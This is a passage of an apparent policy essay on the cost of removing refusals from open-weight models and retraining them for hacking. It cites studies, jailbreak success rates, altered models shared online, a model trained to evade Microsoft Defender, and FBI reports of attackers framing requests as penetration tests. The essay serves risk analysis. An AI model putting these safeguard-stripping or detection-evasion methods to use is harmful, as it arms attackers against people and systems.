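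A hobbyist with $1,000 could pay for one such attempt, but that figure excludes preparation. Researchers at Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment. Some of that paid for a careful experiment, which a criminal would not need, so a newcomer's cost probably lies between the two figures. The cost also depends on the target. Similar attempts on Chrome cost around $100,000 and failed.

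The researchers used GLM-5.3 as Z.ai had released it, without further training, through paid online services, and let it keep trying for up to 48 hours. A reliable check is as useful here as in training, because the attacker can see whether an attempt worked and pay for another if it didn't. For gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues estimated that solving 75% of the professional challenges at least once would take 367 attempts at each. That might be practical on a private copy of a program, but hundreds of failures on somebody else's live system would probably attract attention.

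### What small budgets have bought

Several projects have trained open-weight models for security work at a cost small actors could afford. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with only eight hours of H100 time, worth $20 to $24 at the prices used earlier. That was enough to raise a model's score on a set of beginners' exercises by more than 40% in relative terms, for example from 50% to above 70%. Some of the gain came from using the model better, without changing its weights.

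In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 486 successful attempts at security exercises, all produced by models and checked by software. This raised scores by as much as 11.6 percentage points. The best model, with 32 billion parameters, solved 31.9% of the test challenges on its first attempt. Fine-tuning on so few examples should cost very little, although producing them also meant paying for failed attempts.

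OpenAI gained almost nothing from similar exercises, probably because gpt-oss had already been trained so heavily. Weaker starting models have more to gain, as in mathematics and general conversation. But after training, the 32-billion-parameter model only roughly matched DeepSeek's V3, which anyone could already download. A small group that wants the most capable hacking model would usually do better picking a stronger model than training a weaker one. Training is more useful to someone who needs a model small enough to run cheaply, or who cares about one particular task.

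In 2025, Kyle Avery, a researcher at the security firm Outflank, trained a small open-weight model on a single narrow task, producing malware that Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, a commercial security product, would fail to detect. The work took about three months and cost roughly $1,500. The model succeeded only about 8% of the time, but someone who can test the results in private can discard the failures.

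The $1,500 covered computing but not Avery's time. Three months of full-time work at $100 an hour would come to about $52,000, more than 30 times as much. The project also needed someone who already knew a great deal about evading security products. The budget would not have been much of an obstacle for a criminal group that had such a person. A novice could not have done it with the money alone, though AI agents may since have reduced the engineering skill required.

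### Knowing biology and doing it

In CAISI's July assessment, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models did. The test did not check whether the answers were accurate, so it does not show that GLM-5.2 has more knowledge of biology. Even when a model's answer to a dangerous question is correct, a person may not be able to act on it.

There is good evidence that AI models can help novices answer written biology questions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026), novices worked on biology problems at a computer. Those with access to AI models were about four times as accurate as those without, and on some tests they outscored experts.

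The laboratory results were very different. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. The novices then tried a set of procedures in a real laboratory. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

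The models may still have helped. The percentages correspond to four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect on completion. The AI group also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The most favorable result was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. Across the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI reduced success, to 2.62. A small benefit seems more likely than none, but a fourfold improvement like the one on paper looks unlikely for those models.

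The difference probably comes from what a novice has to supply. A person answering a written question can copy the model's answer, but at a bench they have to carry out the step by hand, notice that something looks wrong and describe it well enough for the model to help. OpenAI's threshold for high risk in biology concerns this kind of help, since a model reaches it by giving novices meaningful assistance in creating known threats. The tests in OpenAI's gpt-oss study could only estimate such assistance indirectly, because they scored the model alone.

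A self-improvement loop built on biology questions would improve the performance that Zhang and colleagues measured. It is much less certain whether the loop would change the outcome that Hong and colleagues measured, and running it could not settle the question. That would take another laboratory trial with people, which would cost far more than running a script to check a flag in a hacking challenge.

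The laboratory trial is also becoming dated, because its participants used models from mid-2025. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025. Newer models may be better at explaining practical work and spotting a novice's mistakes, and people have had more practice using AI models. The trial still suggests that test scores predict laboratory success poorly, but it is weaker evidence of how much a current open-weight model would help.

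## Was human data ever what protected the safeguards?

Most of the biology gain in OpenAI's gpt-oss study came from removing the model's refusals and letting it browse the web, not from teaching it biology. Removing refusals was already cheap in 2023, when open-weight models were too unreliable to write or judge much training data. If the price of human data had protected refusals, removing them would have stayed expensive until models could replace the people who wrote and ranked training examples.

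### A hundred examples and $200

In October 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues reported removing the refusals from Llama 2-Chat, including the 70-billion-parameter version, for less than $200. According to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025), the altered models refused about 1% of unsafe instructions, while the originals had refused all of them.

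Fraser and colleagues describe two other results from that autumn. Xianjun Yang's team removed safeguards with 100 examples and found that the models kept their other abilities. Qiusi Zhan's team did the same to GPT-4 with 340 examples. GPT-4 is a closed model, but OpenAI let some customers train it further through its own service.

People could easily supply that much data. At 15 minutes per example, 100 examples would take one person 25 hours, and 340 would take about two weeks of full-time work. For InstructGPT, by comparison, labelers wrote or ranked answers to tens of thousands of prompts. A developer needs far more data partly because it has to teach the model to refuse dangerous requests but still answer harmless ones that resemble them. Someone who wants a model that refuses nothing doesn't need to teach that distinction.

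The amount of data has not grown with the models either. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) used 51 examples in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, a study of models with up to 405 billion parameters.

### Losing safeguards by accident

A group can also weaken a model's safeguards without meaning to. Fine-tuning changes the weights that produce refusals, and an ordinary training set contains nothing to preserve those refusals. Earlier studies found that Llama 2's safeguards weakened after training on general questions and answers, and even after training on grade-school math. Fraser and colleagues cite later work in which training a model to reason step by step, an ability many small groups want to add, increased the risks even more.

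To measure the effect, the researchers fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two public sets of everyday questions and answers. Each set had 14,624 examples and no safety-related questions. They gave the models 440 unsafe requests and counted how many each one fulfilled. The share of requests fulfilled rose substantially with both models and both datasets. After four passes through one dataset, Llama fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests, depending on random choices during training.

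A model can fulfill a request without giving a harmful answer. On requests for hate speech, Mistral's answers became more toxic on average, and a few were extremely toxic. Llama's average toxicity changed much less, even though it fulfilled more requests.

The researchers also trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions. This did far less damage, and after one pass through one of the sets the model was safer than before. The main cause of the damage therefore seems to be unfamiliar material rather than training itself. That material does not have to come from people. An OpenAI model had written the answers in one of the two original sets, and training on them weakened the safeguards too.

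In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) compared human and synthetic data by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on roughly 15,000 everyday questions, with answers written by people, by one model or by four different models. They then gave each version 886 plain harmful requests and 1,120 combined with a jailbreak prompt, which is text meant to trick a model into complying. Another model scored each answer separately for harmfulness and quality. The last column is calculated from their breakdown of the answers that scored at least four out of five on both.

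| Who wrote the training answers | Critically harmful answers to plain requests | Critically harmful answers with jailbreak prompts | Both harmful and high-quality, with jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 1.3% | 38.0% | about 35% |
| People | 47.2% | 54.5% | about 20% |
| One model | 3.9% | 66.3% | about 57% |
| Four models | 2.1% | 59.4% | about 46% |

On plain requests, training on human-written data weakened safeguards far more than training on synthetic data did. This also held for the larger Llama-3.1-70B, whose rate of critically harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 23.7% after training on human data. With synthetic data, the rate was between 1.9% and 7.7%, depending on which models had written the answers.

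Jailbreak prompts reversed the order for the smaller model. Training on human answers also made the model's answers much worse, so it produced fewer harmful, high-quality answers than the original model did. Training on synthetic data preserved answer quality. A group that tested its model only with plain requests could easily conclude that synthetic training had left the safeguards intact.

Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that human data does more damage to plain refusals because it is less like what the model would write. They measured this difference with perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing among for each token. Llama's median perplexity was 1.3 on its own answers, 2.6 on answers from other small models and 7.0 on human answers. This fits Fraser and colleagues' result from training a model on its own answers.

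The smaller differences in the table, such as the seven points between one model and four, could be noise, since Fraser and colleagues saw a difference of nine points from chance alone. The rise from 1.3% to 47.2% is much too large to be noise. Schaffelder and Gatt used a Llama model as the judge and did not check its scores against human ratings. The human answers were about a third as long as the synthetic ones, so if the judge gave longer answers higher scores, it may have exaggerated the loss of quality.

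Both studies used supervised fine-tuning, and neither tested a self-improvement loop. Such a loop should do less accidental damage than training a model to imitate people, because the model trains on answers it wrote itself.

### The price for GLM-5.3

The early removals involved models that would now count as weak. In September 2026, Anthropic removed the refusals from GLM-5.3, a much stronger model. Vonk (2026) reports in *Open weights, no brakes* that this took about 2,200 GPU hours and cost roughly $4,400. Anthropic estimated that an experienced team would need closer to 600 hours, or $1,200. The original model refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests, while the altered one refused between 2% and 12% and did no worse on science questions.

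The money was spent on computing, and the work needed no human labels. Anthropic's figures assume chips at $2 an hour. At the $2.50 to $3 used for the other estimates here, a first attempt would cost $5,500 to $6,600, and an experienced team would pay $1,500 to $1,800. A student group with $10,000 could afford either, but a hobbyist with $1,000 could not. However, altered copies of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release, so most people who wanted one would not have to make it themselves.

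Removing safeguards has become cheaper relative to model size, at least for people who have done it before. The experienced team spent $1,200 on GLM-5.3, six times the 2023 budget, but the model has nearly 11 times as many parameters as the largest Llama 2-Chat model. That is about $1.60 per billion parameters, compared with up to $2.90 in 2023. Anthropic itself spent more, about $5.80 per billion. The comparison with 2023 is rough because Lermen and colleagues altered several models within their budget, and neither figure includes wages.

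The test on science questions shows that GLM-5.3 kept its knowledge, but not that it remained equally good at long tasks such as breaking into a computer network, where a small loss of reliability at each step can add up. That kind of loss would not affect people who want help with a single question, but it might affect people who want the model to carry out an attack.

Anthropic also tested three ways of getting past the safeguards, with 50 attempts at each in a simulated setting. GLM-5.3 complied 64% of the time with the least effective method, which cost almost nothing and did not change the weights. Another method succeeded 92% of the time, and removing the refusals from the weights succeeded all 50 times. The $1,200 cost of removal overstates how much the safeguards were protecting, because a nearly free method already worked in most attempts in this test.

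Fasano and colleagues report that these attacks did not succeed against safeguarded Claude models. Vonk points out that two of the three could not be tried on Claude because they need a kind of control that Anthropic's service does not give users. Claude did refuse under the third and least effective method, the only one that allows a direct comparison of how well each company trained its model to refuse.

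Vonk also notes that Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion. It sells access to closed models, and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. But CAISI, which sells no models, had made the same general point about GLM-5.2. It found that GLM-5.2 might be more resistant to jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models, but added that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust.

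### What AI feedback adds

Microsoft researchers reported in February 2026 that they had removed refusals from 15 models using a judge model instead of curated data.

This could nearly eliminate the need for human examples, but that need was already small. Replacing 100 examples saves one person about 25 hours, which matters far less than replacing the thousands of human comparisons needed to make a model more helpful. Anthropic removed GLM-5.3's refusals without relying on a self-improvement loop, so a group with the weights had another option that needed no labels.

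In Anthropic's estimate, experience saved much more, cutting the computing from 2,200 hours to 600, a saving of $3,200. A judge model supplies scores, but a newcomer still has to figure out which settings will work and why a run has failed. Training in a loop with a judge may even require more skill than training on a fixed set of examples, because the group also has to check that the judge is rewarding the right thing. AI agents could supply some of that skill, though most of those in PostTrainBench avoided reinforcement learning.

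AI feedback may help most by preserving a model's abilities. In Schaffelder and Gatt's study, training on human answers lowered the quality of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to plain requests from 4.95 to 2.79 out of five, while training on synthetic answers left it at about 4.9. That damage was accidental and came from training on everyday questions, but deliberately removing safeguards with badly chosen human examples could cause similar damage. Training the model on its own answers would probably change it less.

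Even this advantage is limited, because older methods could also preserve a model's abilities. Xianjun Yang's team reported this in 2023 using 100 examples, and GLM-5.3 kept its science scores without AI feedback. Someone who used a poor method in 2023 might have ended up with a model that complied with harmful requests but was less capable. AI feedback may make that mistake less common, but it does not make an otherwise unaffordable project affordable.

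### Why removal costs less than teaching

Removing a model's refusals gives access to knowledge that is already in its weights, which the developer paid for during pre-training. A group that wants to add a new skill has to pay for the training itself.

Removing refusals takes far less computing than strengthening a model with reinforcement learning. Removing GLM-5.3's refusals took about a tenth of the chip time that OpenRSI allows for one reinforcement learning run on a model a sixth of the size, or about 3% by the estimate for an experienced team. Removing refusals also had more effect in OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, where it raised the model's biology scores, while training the model to hack barely changed its performance.

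Removal can therefore expose more in a model that knows more. Dombrowski and colleagues tested this on models from the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. They estimated each model's effective dangerous capability by multiplying two numbers:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions the model gets right on a test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The questions are mostly harmless in themselves, and the researchers read the model's choice from the probabilities it gave to A, B, C and D, so refusals could not lower the score. The compliance rate is the share of a separate set of 1,111 openly dangerous requests that the model answers instead of refusing. The safety gap is the difference in effective dangerous capability before and after the safeguards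 are removed.

Suppose that two models each answer 5% of dangerous requests before removal and 95% afterward. The smaller one gets 40% of the knowledge questions right and the larger one gets 80%:

| Invented model | Accuracy | Capability before removal | Capability after removal | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 40% | 2% | 38% | 36 points |
| Larger | 80% | 4% | 76% | 72 points |

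The safeguards work equally well on both models, and removing them changes both models' willingness to comply by the same amount. But the gap between results before and after removal is twice as large for the larger model, because it scores twice as high on this measure of knowledge. Before removal, the two models look almost equally safe, at 2% and 4%, so testing only the released models would miss most of the difference between them.

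Dombrowski and colleagues found this pattern in the real models. The gap widened with model size, and effective dangerous capability rose substantially after removal.

The measure is crude. A model that guessed at random on the four-option questions would get 25% right, so if its compliance rose from 5% to 95%, it would show a gap of 22.5 points despite knowing nothing. The trend with model size is more informative than any single score. Multiplying compliance by accuracy also assumes that a model is equally likely to comply whether or not it knows the answer, and the compliance test does not check whether the dangerous answers would work. The researchers chose this method because they knew of no test that paired realistic dangerous requests with expert answers, and publishing one would be risky.

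Even a perfect knowledge test would not show how much damage a person could do with the answers, as the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues suggests for biology. The safety gap is probably more informative for hacking, where the model can do much of the work itself. GLM-5.3's hacking scores are close to those of Claude Mythos Preview, so removing GLM-5.3's refusals exposes far more capability than removing Llama 2-Chat's did in 2023. A more capable open-weight model also has more to expose when its refusals are removed, even if its developer trained it to refuse as reliably as the previous one.

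## What has happened outside the laboratory?

People have removed the safeguards from open-weight models thousands of times and published the results. There is much less evidence of what people do with those models. The table sorts the public record into four kinds of case, the last of which is a criminal group training a model in a self-improvement loop.

| Kind of case | Public record as of early December 2026 |
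|---|---|
| Hobbyists publish altered models | More than 6,500 models on one website in July |
| Companies sell access to altered models | One company that news reports describe in detail |
| Criminals use open-weight models | Confirmed by the FBI, without a total; two named campaigns, but no model identified for either |
| A criminal group runs a full self-improvement loop | No known case |

### Counting altered models

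Hugging Face is a website where people share AI models. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (Michigan Public, May 2026) reports that the site listed over 6,000 models altered with one popular technique, up from about 600 in 2024. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an investigation for the news site Transformer, found more than 6,500 models there in July with tags meaning that someone had removed their safeguards. The July count covers several tags, so the tenfold rise since 2024 is better evidence of growth than the difference between the May and July counts.

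Software that automates the work probably explains much of that rise. The maker of one such program says in The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) that people have used it to create more than 3,500 altered models since 2025, and that these models have been downloaded 13 million times. The maker also reports removing the safeguards from a new Google model within 90 minutes of its release.

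It is hard to estimate the number of users from these numbers, since one person can download the same model many times. The number of models is also imprecise, because several people may alter the same original or publish copies of one altered model compressed to different sizes. Uploaders choose their own tags, so the count misses untagged altered models and includes tagged models that still refuse most requests. Sokhansanj's 2025 study of 8,608 model pages on Hugging Face, *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, also found that the number of altered models was growing.

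Some hobbyists' alterations seem to be about as thorough as a laboratory's. According to Stokel-Walker, one uploader claims that an altered GLM-5.3 refuses 7.5% of harmful requests, which is within the range for Anthropic's altered copy. The two tests differed and the uploader's figure is unconfirmed, but it is plausible because the work costs so little.

### One model taken down

Hugging Face prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. Removing a model's refusals does not clearly break this rule, because the altered model will answer harmless questions as readily as harmful ones. The rule depends on what the uploader designed the model to do, and often the only evidence is the uploader's description.

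In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still had other altered models on the site, including another version of GLM-5.3. Other people's models also remained, some advertised for attacks. The creators of one claimed that tests had shown it could produce working ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Hugging Face did not respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one such model and left others.

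People who make these models argue that an altered model isn't necessarily harmful. The developer of one removal program, who calls the original safety training "censorship", told Stokel-Walker that the process "turns a model into an answering machine" and does nothing else. Andrew Arditi, who helped discover the mechanism behind the popular technique, says he feels "a bit torn" about such models.

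The cybersecurity expert Alan Woodward accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but thinks distributing the results to everyone is different. This seems right for people with little technical skill, who might never have managed to make such a model themselves. For a skilled group, a published copy saves a modest sum.

Takedowns also have a limited effect when people have already saved copies. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that in 2025, after the website Civitai banned image models that imitate real people, users organized to save the models and uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. When journalists reported similar image tools there, the company removed some, but Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found many others still available.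 Language models can be much larger and so harder to save, but thousands of people may have downloaded a popular one before a platform removes it.

### An altered model for $20 a month

At the end of August 2026, a start-up released an altered version of GLM-5.3 as a commercial product. Sun Media's *AI安全擔憂之際* (2026) reports that the company aims it at offensive security work and at testing AI agents, and says it keeps the original's programming and reasoning abilities. The altered model still refuses to write sexual content involving children or text about self-harm. Access costs $20 a month, according to *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (Mills, 2026).

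The subscription price matters mainly because GLM-5.3 is expensive to run. Renting enough H100 chips to hold its uncompressed weights costs about $48 to $57 an hour, so a month's subscription costs less than renting those chips for half an hour. Free downloads of altered models save users the cost of altering a large model themselves, and a hosted service also spreads the cost of running it across many customers.

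A customer gives up some privacy in return, because the company can see requests that pass through its servers. This might deter careful criminals more than legitimate security testers.

Critics quoted by Sun Media are more concerned about the precedent. The investor Ejaaz Amahadeen expects a gray market for companies that want models without safeguards. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, objects that an American company is selling dangerous capabilities without oversight.

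Hackers were already buying malicious models, prompts that get around safeguards, and stolen access to commercial services from other criminals, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. Roye Bass, an analyst at the security company Halcyon, told Axios that attackers could now make their own versions by downloading GLM-5.2. Cheap open-weight models may therefore take business from some of these sellers. There is no good count of the sellers, and some may be reselling an ordinary model under a new name.

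### What attackers used in autumn 2026

On November 24, 2026, the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. The attackers were using agent frameworks, programs that let a model plan and carry out a break-in, which were originally built for authorized security tests. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC largely attributed the attackers' lower costs to such frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell unauthorized access to models that run on a company's servers, so open-weight models are only one of the cheap options.

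The FBI had issued an alert about one of these frameworks on November 13. JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), which reprints the alert, dates the framework's misuse to at least August. The framework has no model of its own and can use either closed or open ones. On the attackers' machines that investigators analyzed, Chinese models were the most common, especially a low-cost family from DeepSeek. The FBI attributes that family's popularity to its abilities, its price and its "lack of observable guardrails when framed for penetration testing".

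If an attacker can get a model's help by calling a break-in an authorized test, they have little reason to alter the model. The thousands of altered models on Hugging Face may therefore have had little to do with the attacks that the FBI describes. The attackers also could have paid to use the same models online instead of downloading the weights, and the FBI does not say which they did.

The alert describes two campaigns. In one, financially motivated attackers stole personal information about roughly 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In the other, attackers compromised customers of a cloud backup service and tried to sign in to more than 2,250 connected accounts. The FBI does not identify the model used in either case. Researchers also found over 1,600 of the framework's control panels exposed on the internet, but some could belong to legitimate testers.

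The framework's developer withdrew it on October 8 after reports of abuse, but copies and a paid version remained available, much as the banned image models had.

A second FBI notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), issued on December 5, describes campaigns since at least October against organizations that include government and law enforcement. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, explains that the FBI now uses "super intelligence" for artificial intelligence in general, not only for unusually powerful models, under an executive order. Skinner adds that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

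Some of these attackers may be backed by a government rather than being criminals or small actors. The FBI has not identified who carried out the attacks on government targets, but InternetUA's *ФБР* (2026) relays a *New York Times* report that US officials increasingly suspect hackers linked to China. The Chinese government denies it. A group backed by a government could have far more than $100,000 to spend.

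The FBI and the NCSC describe attackers who connect existing models to existing software and work faster as a result. The FBI does not mention retraining in its account of either month's attacks, and neither do the passages of the NCSC's post that Martin reports. The FBI's December account also does not mention open-weight models. The NCSC adds that the weaknesses the attackers exploit are not new, and that standard security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen.

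### Lambert's argument and the case against it

On October 6, 2026, before either agency had described these attacks, Nathan Lambert argued that open-weight models had caused little visible harm. He saw little public evidence that much had changed more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, although the model had reached roughly the same level as Claude Mythos Preview. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April, some commentators predicted a disaster if criminals got hold of it. Lambert wrote that even if it had leaked then, the result would have looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk".

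The security researcher Joshua Saxe had taken a similar position in July in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026). Saxe accepts that attackers can remove an open-weight model's safeguards and fine-tune it to be better at attacking, but points out that no crisis had followed. Saxe thinks defenders could gain more from AI because they outnumber attackers, have more chips and can check software before releasing it.

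Then, in late October, companies disclosed an unusual number of critical software flaws, reports of hacks increased, and people began to call the month "Black October". On October 30, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) partly revised the argument. Lambert largely stood by it but was "nervous about it", and doubted that "fine" was the right word for a forced and expensive change in how companies maintain software. He also gave more credit to AI safety researchers who had predicted a period of instability.

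Lambert maintained that a working exploit is only one part of an attack. In Epoch AI's Firefox test, for example, an attacker would still have needed to set up a malicious website and get people to visit it. He also acknowledged that he is not a security expert.

Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic viewed the same model's release very differently. They concluded in September that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards "significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors", although they accepted that defenders could benefit too. Uren (2026) had gone further in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. He took a warning from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, to mean that governments no longer believed they could keep powerful hacking AI away from malicious users.

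Later events weakened Lambert's evidence more than his conclusion. The FBI now dates misuse of the framework to August, so attacks were already under way while he saw little sign of harm. Official accounts also lagged behind the attacks. As of November 3, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of newly found flaws, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks going back to September. The two statements cover different things and could both be accurate, but they suggest that a month with few public reports of attacks is weak evidence of safety.

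There is also little evidence that GLM-5.3 caused the rise. Attackers mostly chose cheaper models, and the framework had come out only in July, so better software may explain more of the change than better models do. The jump in disclosed flaws is also hard to interpret, because defenders use AI to find and fix flaws. So far, events fit Lambert's prediction of an acceleration better than predictions of a disaster. They are also compatible with the claim that open-weight models give attackers significant help, which could be true even if the harm fell far short of a disaster.

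### Why a criminal loop could go unseen

No known public report describes a criminal group running a full self-improvement loop. Such a group would have good reasons to keep quiet, and it could do the training without any AI company watching. OpenAI can detect a customer who misuses ChatGPT and close the account. Travis Lanham, a founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that someone running an open-weight model locally can fine-tune it against particular targets "with zero visibility to any provider or defender".

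The victim of an AI-assisted attack probably would not notice whether the attacker had used a retrained model or an ordinary one. The signs of such an attack that the FBI lists include rapid bursts of network traffic and accounts created within seconds, which an attacker could produce with either kind of model. Even an investigator who recovered the altered weights might not be able to tell whether someone had trained them with human labels or automatic scores, since both methods leave a file of changed numbers. Proof would probably require the training records or an account from a member of the group.

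In the FBI's analysis, investigators could see which models the attackers' machines were using, and most were ordinary, low-cost ones. A retrained model shared by many groups would probably have shown up in this sample, but a single group using its own model in private could easily have been missed.

Another possibility is that no criminal group has tried. Attackers who exploit familiar weaknesses with an off-the-shelf model may gain little from months of training, and many lack the skill to do it. Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint told Axios that much of the AI-generated malware that researchers had found wasn't very good, and that attackers' skill in using AI had not caught up with their ambitions. But a criminal with Kyle Avery's skills could afford the training, since Avery's malware project needed little computing.

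## What do release policies assume about the cost of changing a model?

Developers' and governments' policies on releasing weights rest on assumptions about what it takes to alter a model. They mostly count computing or expertise, and some count no cost at all. The price of human data barely appears, though it should if it were an important barrier. This weakens the idea that human labelers protected released models, and it means that cheap AI feedback does little to undermine these policies. A bigger problem is that some of the policies set limits thousands of times above what it takes to remove a strong model's refusals.

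### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

When OpenAI tested gpt-oss, it assumed an attacker with expertise, good training software and a seven-figure computing budget. Wallace and colleagues also assumed that this attacker could "collect in-domain data for harmful capabilities", so the attacker does have to gather data. But the researchers did not list human labels as a cost, and they used another OpenAI model, o3, to help produce one of their training sets. Their test therefore depends on the price of human data only implicitly, if at all.

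The evaluator METR reviewed OpenAI's testing method before the release, under a nondisclosure agreement. METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) lists 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine of them. One recommendation that METR considered urgent was to clarify OpenAI's assumptions about the computing, expertise and data available to attackers with few resources. OpenAI responded by publishing the description above.

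The review also describes a case that OpenAI left out. A biology start-up might retrain the model extensively for its own work and publish the new weights, which an attacker could then download without paying for the training. An attacker's own budget is therefore a poor guide to what they can get if better-funded groups publish their results. People already publish models whose refusals they have removed.

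According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card*, the company asked whether fine-tuning could bring the model to "High" capability in biology or hacking, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. It answered no to both. Outsiders can't easily check the first answer, because OpenAI has not published clear criteria for "High". It told METR that it had set thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry but did not share them.

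OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in 2026 to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union, instead sorts models into tiers by what they can do, without considering the cost of altering them. OpenAI treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, which allows for later improvement but doesn't estimate its cost. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing a new version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy it had applied to gpt-oss.

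### Meta's framework and Meta's releases

Under the current version of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated April 7, 2026, Meta considers "adversaries capable of modifying model behavior through continued training" for open-weight releases. It also commits to training a model in the dangerous subject before releasing the weights, to estimate the most an attacker could achieve. Meta "may" take into account money and other barriers, such as "access to compute, restricted materials, or lab facilities", but its examples do not include human data.

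Applied strictly, these rules would be hard to meet. If a model could contribute substantially to a biological attack, one of Meta's illustrative conditions for release is that it refuse or safely answer at least 80% of a set of dangerous requests, and at least 40% when under attack. Anthropic's altered copy of GLM-5.3 refused only 2% to 12% of harmful requests, though on a different test. If Meta counts retraining as an attack, as its general rule for open weights suggests, a dangerous model with refusals as fragile as GLM-5.3's could not meet this condition. Meta could then publish the weights only of models it judged not dangerous to begin with.

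Meta has not always tested for retraining in practice. Its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (May 11, 2026), which covers an open-weight programming model with 32 billion parameters, leaves out malicious retraining because it assumes an attacker who is "not an expert in large language model development". The report applies the previous version of the framework, and Meta says it intends to test retraining in future.

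Even if most malicious users can't retrain a model, that is a poor reason to skip the test, because they can download a copy that somebody else has altered or use software that automates the removal of refusals.

Meta based its decision mainly on a comparison with three open-weight models that people could already download. The new model solved 10 of 40 professional hacking challenges, as did Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, while gpt-oss-120b solved 11 and Llama 4 Maverick solved 7. This is reasonable evidence that the release added little, but the scores may partly reflect whether a model attempts a challenge as well as whether it can solve it. Meta noticed that gpt-oss sometimes described how to approach a challenge without attempting it, possibly because of its safety training. Someone who modified gpt-oss to attempt every challenge might get a higher score from it.

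Meta used a similar comparison in August 2026, when it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from its larger Muse Spark. According to the model card on Hugging Face's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* page, the framework's rules for "Frontier AI" do not cover Glimmer because it is generally less capable than Spark. Meta still assessed Glimmer, and found it less capable in biology and chemistry than larger open-weight models. For hacking, Meta inferred a rating of "moderate or lower" from the rating it had given Muse Spark 1.0.

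That inference has a possible gap, because the framework requires Meta to fine-tune a model for hacking when assessing an open-weight release but not a closed one. If Meta rated Muse Spark 1.0 only for closed use, the inherited rating would not account for the hacking ability that fine-tuning could add to Glimmer. Glimmer's smaller size makes a large unexpected gain less likely but does not rule it out.

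Glimmer's model card also lists writing training data and judging other models' answers as intended uses, so Meta is offering it partly as a substitute for human labelers. A compressed version runs on a single consumer graphics card.

### Chinese developers and Chinese rules

Several of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, whose release practices vary. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, which ask companies to define the risks they would consider intolerable. It later briefly delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights for safety testing. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under a permissive license with an added condition that very large commercial products display the model's name. None of these measures includes an estimate of what modifying a model would cost. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a comparison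 of open-weight policy in several countries, found that developers' safety practices differed widely and that no standards were commonly adopted.

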